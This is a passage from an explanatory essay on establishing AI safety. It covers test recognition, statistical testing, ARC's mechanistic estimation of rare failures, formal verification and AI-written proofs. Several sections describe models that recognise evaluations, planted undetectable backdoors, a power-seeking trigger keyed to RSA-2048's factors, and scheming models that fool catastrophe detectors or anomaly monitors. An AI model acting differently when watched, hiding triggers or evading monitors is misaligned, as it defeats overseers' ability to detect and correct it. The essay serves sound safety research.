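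Current models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in real use, but such beliefs can strongly affect behaviour. In the o3 experiments described earlier, the rate of broken promises changed almost tenfold with the model's beliefs about its grader.

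One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *Training Away the Ability to Tell Evals from Deployment* introduces a training method that makes a model worse at telling tests from deployment, and reports a larger effect than activation steering, the usual approach. Lowering r makes test results more informative. The developer still has to check that the training has removed the model's ability to recognise tests, not just the visible signs of that ability.

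The Alignment Research Center argues that even a very careful deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, or real use for a test. A catastrophic action is usually too complicated to perform by accident, so a deceptive model should be more likely than a harmless one to take such an action in testing. That chance may be far too small to detect by sampling, which is one reason to try estimating it from the model's internals instead.

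### What large-scale testing can establish

A single failure in testing proves that the failure is possible, and an ability shown in testing is a firm minimum for what the model can do. Testing can also put a useful upper limit on the rate of failures that are tolerable when rare. If a company can accept a certain mistake once in 10,000 requests, 30,000 tests without that mistake on a fair sample of its traffic are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, and the company can repeat the tests as its traffic changes. For failures whose probabilities follow the trend that Jones and colleagues found, a developer can also get a rough warning before release. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can respond to a rise in the highest ones before a failure occurs.

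Engineers can sometimes change a system so that a modest claim is enough. Bishop and colleagues describe how this happened in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original safety requirement allowed the software in its main protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also protect the reactor. Later tests on a representative sample of demands supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

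An AI developer could try the same approach by adding a second safeguard, but would need evidence that the two don't fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If they always fail on the same demands, the second safeguard adds nothing. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because inputs difficult for one program tended to be difficult for the others.

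## Can the chance of a rare failure be worked out from a model's internals?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use a model's weights to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in testing, and then to train the model until that estimate is low enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a *catastrophe detector*, C. This is a slow, careful program, perhaps built from many copies of an existing AI model, that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. If M(x) is the output of model M on input x, and inputs come from a distribution D, the probability of a catastrophe is

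E_D[C(M(x))]

One process adjusts D to raise this number while another adjusts M to lower it. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker looks for a dangerous distribution of inputs instead of a single dangerous input. It requires developers to calculate the number even when catastrophes are too rare to appear in any sample.

Knowing how a model works can make that much easier. Suppose that C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that the structure of M and D makes the conditions independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Anyone relying on samples alone would need about 10^18 trials to see one. Anyone who knew the structure could estimate the three conditions separately, with about a million trials each, and multiply the results. (A million trials would show each condition only about once, which is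 enough for a rough figure. A hundred million trials each would give every probability to within about 10%.)

Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them relies on the conditions being independent. If the conditions always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product, but the three separate estimates would not change.

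### Deducing instead of extrapolating

ARC wants its estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they follow from the model's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It has no formal definition of the word, but it gives an example. A program takes 100 binary digits and returns a number, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as

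100 / 2^100 ≈ 8 × 10^−29

because it counts the hundred known results and keeps its original estimate of 0 for all the others.

ARC argues that if the program really does always return 1, there is a reason for it, and the method should output 1 once someone supplies that reason. Withholding that answer until then can seem perverse, but it is useful against a model that behaves well on every input its testers try and badly elsewhere.

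Most current models are *neural networks*, which pass numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. The numbers inside the network are its *activations*. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies the same rule to neurons and their activations. Someone using a mechanistic method may not conclude that two neurons are usually active together just because they were on 100 samples. The aim is to break a model into "pieces that can't conspire against you".

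A small circuit gives an example of a structural reason. It outputs 1 when (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true, where each x is a random binary digit. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. Pointing out the shared digit corrects the estimate without running the circuit. ARC's *no-coincidence principle* is the conjecture that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that can be stated fairly briefly.

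### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC turned this conjecture into a standard that it could test its methods against. A network's *architecture* is its fixed layout, which the weights, θ, fill in. The *matching sampling principle* holds that every architecture has an estimator, G, that works for any weights. G receives the weights, an explanation π that is at most about as long as the weights, and a tolerance ε that sets the accuracy. It must meet three requirements:

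- It takes about as long as running the model on 1/ε² inputs, or less.
- Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)], where Var is the variance.
- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, G can run for as long as it would take to run 10,000 samples, and its estimate has to be about as accurate as their average.

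That would not help with the catastrophe in the earlier example. For an event of probability p = 10^−18, the variance is almost exactly p, so the standard deviation is about 10^−9 and the permitted error is 0.01 × 10^−9 = 10^−11, or ten million times p. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

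It doesn't require more in general because some facts have no structural reason. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary digits but only the first ten affect its output, and that by chance 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten digits give a 1. The explanation can include the fact that only ten digits matter, but G has to compute the 49% by checking the settings. Checking all of them takes 1,024 runs, while random sampling needs about 10,000 to distinguish 49% from 50%. If G has time for only 512 runs, it must assume that half of the remaining settings give a 1, and it does only slightly better than sampling.

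As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the model a second input, a *context* c, chosen at random. In a chatbot, c might be the topic of a request and x its wording. The requirement becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The explanation is too short to list an answer for every context, so it has to describe how the model works. The principle combines worst-case and average-case assumptions, since it covers the worst possible weights but only the average context. G may therefore be badly wrong about a few contexts. ARC thinks it would be unreasonable to require accuracy for every context c, since c could be an arbitrary program unrelated to the explanation.

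An explanation also has to be found before it can be used. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a training algorithm T turns a string of random digits, s, into the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E turns the same digits into an explanation for those weights, E(s), and takes about as long as T. It would follow the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The error is now averaged over s as well as c. If explaining a model took as much compute as training it, the total compute would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

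### Rare outputs of small language models

Before ARC settled on this principle, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways of estimating low probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens that the model would produce next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but the values for the rarest tokens are rough because those tokens would appear only about four times. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

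Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the token more likely. One adjusted each part of the input separately. The other made a chain of small changes to whole inputs and did better on the larger models.

Two other methods used *activation extrapolation*, which records a model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values not found in that sample. The more sophisticated method splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token.

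Both kinds of importance sampling did best. Splitting the activations came next, and a simpler extrapolation that fitted a bell curve to the model's scores barely improved on ordinary sampling. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls this a negative result for ARC's methods because the approach closest to ARC's own did worse than a search for bad inputs.

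Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-digit binary number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling fails. But the hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular hash is about 1 in 2^256. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the bad inputs that the search found, while using an estimate based on activations might remove failures that nobody has found.

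The experiment was much simpler than a realistic catastrophe. A developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but a harmful plan might take thousands of tokens and involve other software.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), a simple kind of network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The researchers chose the weights at random and tried to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

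The method, *cumulant propagation*, summarises the activations in each layer by statistics called *cumulants*, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The cumulants of the inputs are known, so the method uses them to calculate approximate cumulants for the first layer, then works layer by layer to the output. Tracking higher orders takes longer but makes the answer more accurate if the layers are wide enough.

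For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional only to n/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows.

In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations when there were two hidden layers (those between input and output), and 10 to 100 times as accurate with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues' program was unoptimised and often took longer to run than sampling.

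They also made the network's final step a test of whether a number exceeded 3, which rarely happened. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the method had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many samples would miss such an event about 99% of the time. The method outperformed all the alternatives until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that.

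This is the clearest evidence that anyone can calculate the probability of a rare event from a network's weights when sampling would find no instances of it. But the guarantee is average-case, since it limits the error averaged over random networks. The estimate for a particular network may be far off, and trained networks are very different from random ones.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) adapted the method to 32-layer networks for ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, but sampling-based entries won the contest's first phase on raw score.

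Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between their outputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The hope is that this kind of training could teach a model to avoid a disaster that never appears in its training examples.

### Turning the worst case into a typical one

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network has random weights before training. The missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the high-order cumulants it ignores are small. Training can make some of these large, and the explanation would have to identify which ones.

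ARC's main idea is to find a different distribution, one from which the trained weights would be a typical draw. For example, a network's second half might be an exact copy of its first. This would be extremely unlikely if the weights were independent and random, so an estimator designed for networks with such weights might fail on it. But the network is typical of those made by choosing one half at random and copying it. If the explanation of the weights describes that process, a method that is accurate for typical draws should work on this network. The explanation also compresses the weights, because it needs to specify only half of them.

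Real networks would need subtler descriptions. ARC's overview uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random digits it used are enough to reproduce AlphaZero's weights, but only by repeating the whole training run. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. According to the overview, ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

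Cryptography suggests that the finished weights may not be enough to find such a description. Most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This means scrambling programs so that nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, if the two are equally long and behave identically. ARC concludes in its overview that analysing model weights scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case.

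A *backdoor* is a hidden way of changing a model's output by making a slight, secret change to its input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir studied a simple type of network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest trainer can give such a network a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with its random numbers.

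ARC therefore thinks that somebody has to watch the training and record structure as it appears. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the observer would have to know how the trainer produced the random numbers, because the numbers themselves look normal. Their theorem rules out a method that could find every backdoor in every network from the weights alone. But it concerns a person who plants a backdoor on purpose, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training hides anything so well.

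Watching the training doesn't remove the dependence on D. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive models with a distribution broad enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model might receive in real use. This fails in Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then tries to seize power. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when he proposed the example, so any distribution that developers could construct would give the right factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be practically zero, and training the model to lower it would change nothing. Yet the risk would jump to near certainty once somebody published the factors. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it will need a more sophisticated method for such cases, and nobody has proposed one.

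### Good results for the wrong reasons

All of these estimates also rely on the catastrophe detector, which a clever model might fool. As a remedy, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether a good result came about in the usual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. In a set of trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. A monitor with an explanation of those examples could raise an alarm if the cameras showed the diamond for some other reason, such as tampering. Developers would then train the model to avoid anomalies as well as catastrophes.

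It is hard to say what counts as the usual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, a kind of attack that never appeared in the examples. The AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. It has acted honestly, but its method is completely new, so the monitor may raise a false alarm. Missing a real betrayal is more dangerous. A scheming model behaves well in training to gain power, and later betrays its developers for the same reason, so a monitor that checks for unusual motives would miss the betrayal.

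ARC has considered testing for faked camera pictures by checking whether the pictures would still match if some of the AI's actions were removed. Half-finished tampering tends to leave the pictures inconsistent, so if one camera would then show the diamond and another an empty vault, the AI was probably faking the pictures. But this test could wrongly implicate an honest AI that is protecting the cameras from a robber who is trying to tamper with them. Removing half of the AI's actions would leave half of the cameras unprotected, and the robber's tampering would make the pictures inconsistent. ARC had no answer to this problem when Matolcsi wrote.

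*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports an experiment with simpler detectors that looked for unusual patterns inside language models. The detectors distinguished normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not all. ARC's more ambitious version is mostly on hold, and according to ARC's overview, nobody has yet managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

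### Real data and something to aim for

A theorem about random inputs is of limited use for a chatbot, whose inputs come from people. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10^−12

But people who write unkind prompts may be more likely to write untrue ones too. That correlation is a fact about people, so nobody can deduce it from the weights unless the model has learned it. ARC has replied that its methods need only as much information as the model has. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this means and still couldn't explain it.

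ARC's overview accepts that developers will have to learn about the data by sampling, since nobody can deduce, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. It argues that this is safe because nothing has selected the facts of nature to fool people, whereas training may have selected a model's weights to do so. The argument is reasonable for homework questions, but attackers choose their requests to make a model fail.

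Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation in its internals. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) points out that a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" simply because its training data did. Any explanation of the model has to take some facts like this about the data as given. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" could also be taken as given, the explanation would leave out any deception behind the behaviour.

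A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational setting, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. The method can leave only facts about outside data unexplained, and it should prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but a rule that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

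Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations would waste effort. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both, and the effort could go into rediscovering Newton's theory instead of looking for deception. The same ARC researcher answered that researchers no longer have to choose which topics to explain, because the explanation describes the structure of the whole model as training builds it. This goal is clearer but more ambitious, and ARC has not yet achieved it for a realistic trained network.

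Even with a perfect estimator, developers would have to specify what it should estimate, as a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, which is the specification problem again. In its overview, ARC calls this the most neglected part of the programme. ARC favours an AI that defers to what its user would later decide on hard questions, but the function would then have to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that it has improved.

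In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano reduces the programme to two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers at about 10%. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

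## What does a mathematical proof of safety guarantee?

A mathematical proof can cover every case, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried and ARC's estimates cover a distribution of inputs. In *formal verification*, engineers describe a program or design mathematically and prove that it has some property in every case the description allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this technique to advanced AI systems and their effects on the world. The paper compares this to progress in bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

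### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. In a simple version, an AI proposes an action with a proof that it is acceptable, and a *gatekeeper* program allows the action only if the proof is correct.

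Nobody has to understand the AI's weights for this to work. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the world may be easier to describe than a capable AI's way of acting in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing chess well. They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
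| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

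Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked. Their definition also allows asymptotic guarantees, which hold only in the limit as computation increases. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

The highest level for world models assumes the worst case, with no restrictions on what the world could be like. Few useful specifications could hold under that assumption, because almost any action would do harm in some imaginable world.

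### A self-driving car

A self-driving car is one of eight applications sketched in the paper. The specification is a "rulebook" of driving rules, some of which take priority over others. A smaller set of core rules applies when the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. The world model describes the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Experts write parts of this model, and other parts come from data. Neural networks recognise objects, predict how they will move and plan the route. During the drive, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

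Some invented figures show how a proof might work for a single rule, that the car must not hit pedestrians. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres

Suppose also that the brakes fail in one in a million emergency stops, and that nobody steps out less than 15 metres ahead. The verifier can then prove that the probability of hitting a pedestrian is at most one in a million per encounter.

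This proof doesn't need an estimate of how often people step out. The world model lists a set of things that a pedestrian might do, without giving them probabilities, and the verifier has to check the rule for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues call this *nondeterminism*, and it is one way for the framework to represent Knightian uncertainty. If B is the set of possible behaviours and δ is the proved limit, the guarantee is

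max over b in B of P_b(the specification fails) ≤ δ

As in maxmin expected utility, the calculation uses probabilities where people have them (for the brakes) and assumes the worst about the rest.

If the modellers assumed instead that only one pedestrian in a thousand steps out, they could claim a risk of one in a billion. But that claim would fail if people started stepping out more often because the cars always stop. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly worry that tests of self-driving cars may become out of date if human drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively near them.

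The set B can't include every possible case. If a pedestrian could appear directly in front of the bumper, no moving car would satisfy the rule. The modellers have to leave such cases out, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### The chance that the model is wrong

A child who runs out from behind a van ten metres ahead breaks the assumption in this example. The car may hit the child even though the proof contains no mistake. Let m be the probability that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. If both are right, the risk is at most δ. If either is wrong, the cautious assumption is that harm follows. Therefore

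overall risk ≤ δ + m

If a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its model omits some dangerous mechanism, the overall limit is 1.0001%. Tightening the proved limit to one in a billion only lowers the overall limit to 1.0000001%. In Bishop and colleagues' example, the expert's 1% doubt likewise accounted for almost all of the failure rate.

The true risk may be much lower, since a missing mechanism won't always cause harm. If it caused harm in one encounter in 1,000, a 1% chance that it exists would add only one in 100,000 to the risk per encounter. But developers can't calculate this added risk for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. They still need to test the car by driving it and comparing what happens with the model's predictions, to look for signs of such a mechanism.

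Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for systems that act repeatedly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that they have proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε, the probability of failure at each step, is one in a million, the probability of staying safe is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

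One proposed remedy is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they reduce the total risk only if developers use their observations to correct the model between periods. Otherwise, the model has as many chances to be wrong over a series of short approvals as over one long approval.

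Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues, in effect, that m will be large for the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) treats Dickson's essay as one of the two most substantial critiques of the framework, which Ammann co-authored.

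Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing computer was free of design errors for every permitted input, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

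Engineers can also calculate how likely a bridge or a drone is to fail, but Dickson regards such figures as estimates and objects to calling them guarantees. He thinks the framework's advocates mostly hope for proofs that AI systems will never cause certain harms. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. His reply describes the 2024 paper fairly but doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because a proved limit on a probability is only as reliable as the model behind it.

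Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model, and that nobody has the initial data a model would need. His main example is another of the paper's applications, in which an AI checks that the risk from a DNA sequence is below a set limit before a machine makes the DNA. Dickson believes that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. As for data, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

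Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A *sound overapproximation* allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the test is too hard for current technology.

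The suggestion avoids simulating a whole body, but it also proves less. It would show only that a virus can't enter a cell in this way. Dickson had mentioned another route, in which somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Biologists would still have to judge whether the list of routes was complete.

In the discussion of Ammann's reply, another of the framework's co-authors proposed a simpler safeguard, a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. Proving that the machine obeys the list requires no biology, but whoever approves the list must still make the biological judgement.

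Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework's paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He also said that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. But monitoring would still be useful because it checks the world model, which the proof assumes is correct, and so can reduce the harm if that model is wrong. It does so only if the error shows up in time to act, as when a car slows down on a road that turns out to be icy. It would not help if the error showed up only after a virus had been released, because nobody could recall the virus.

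His first criticism is harder to answer. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation. The designers had difficulty modelling the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the simulation's error, which makes the simulation an estimate by Dickson's standard.

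Ammann also doubts that the framework can make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended to specify formally, and recommends it for problems such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann therefore concedes much of Dickson's case, since one of his examples was a chatbot spreading misinformation.

The dispute is sharper under adversarial selection, when an AI looks for gaps in the rules its design must follow. A defender of proofs told Dickson that bridges last for centuries because engineers follow well-tested design rules, so an AI could supply a bridge design and a proof that the design follows those rules. A critic answered that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow them all.

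### What verified software has achieved

Software suits formal verification better than viruses do, because a program is already a precise set of instructions. The best-known success is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, verified 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C code. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 27 for every verified line of code. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years.

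The proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The mathematical description is nondeterministic, meaning that other programs can do anything the hardware permits. The proof therefore covers ordinary, faulty and malicious programs, however often they misbehave. This approach works here because the kernel strictly limits what other programs can reach.

Verification also found many errors that had not shown up when the code was used. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification then uncovered another 144.

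The original proof assumed that the hardware, the short sections in assembly language and the *compiler* (the program that translates C into machine instructions) worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the translated program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. seL4's developers still run tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct. They also cite a study of CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, in which researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code. The researchers found no bugs in the parts of CompCert where every other compiler they tested had bugs.

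DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach against human attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA first gave professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, including a small four-rotor drone, along with the documentation and source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take control of the drone in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

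Researchers then rebuilt the drone's software, with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three things about it:

- Attacks that exploit errors in how a program uses memory would not work.
- The drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.
- The motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the drone.

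Sixteen months into the project, the hackers got another six weeks with full access to the code and designs, and this time they could not break in. The rebuilt drone still lacked some of the original's functions, with only about 80% of its satellite navigation in place.

These proofs cover the worst case within a narrow set of attacks. The proofs assume that an attacker may know everything about the drone and send it any message, but can't touch it or exploit faulty hardware. Fisher and colleagues note that an attacker could still jam the radio signal. The proofs also don't rule out a crash in high wind, or a legitimate operator flying the drone into a crowd.

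Together, the proofs and the failed six-week attack are better evidence than either would be alone, at least for the kind of attack the proofs cover. The failed attack is weak evidence about attackers who use other methods, but the proofs rule out whole classes of method. The failed attack also gives some reason to believe that the assumptions behind the proofs matched the real drone.

### When AI writes the proofs

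At seL4's rate of progress, verifying the millions of lines in an ordinary operating system would take thousands of person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that AI would do most of this work. Proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find, so people need to trust only the proof checker, not the AI that writes the proofs. The checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

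AI has since become extremely good at finding proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematical results, and Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each. Many of the papers came with code for *Lean*, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs.

In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a more general version by Anthropic's models, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. That is 87 times as long as seL4's proof, although proofs by different authors in different languages can differ greatly in length for the same amount of reasoning. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each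 released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a decades-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation, with versions for Lean. (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the two proofs in December.)

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with modelling and specification in time. He was right about proofs. These results don't test his prediction about modelling and specification, because mathematicians had already stated the famous conjectures precisely. Nobody has stated "this system will not harm people" with the same precision.

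Even in mathematics, a correct proof can prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But in Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

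Engineers would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. For example, engineers might mean to prove that a car never hits a pedestrian, but write a specification that covers only the pedestrians its sensors detect. A car with poor sensors could meet that specification and still hit pedestrians.

Xena counts 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

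The checking was still valuable. OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Checking that a statement means what its author intended can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To be sure that it proves the right theorem, someone would have to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena published a post about the proof, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions.

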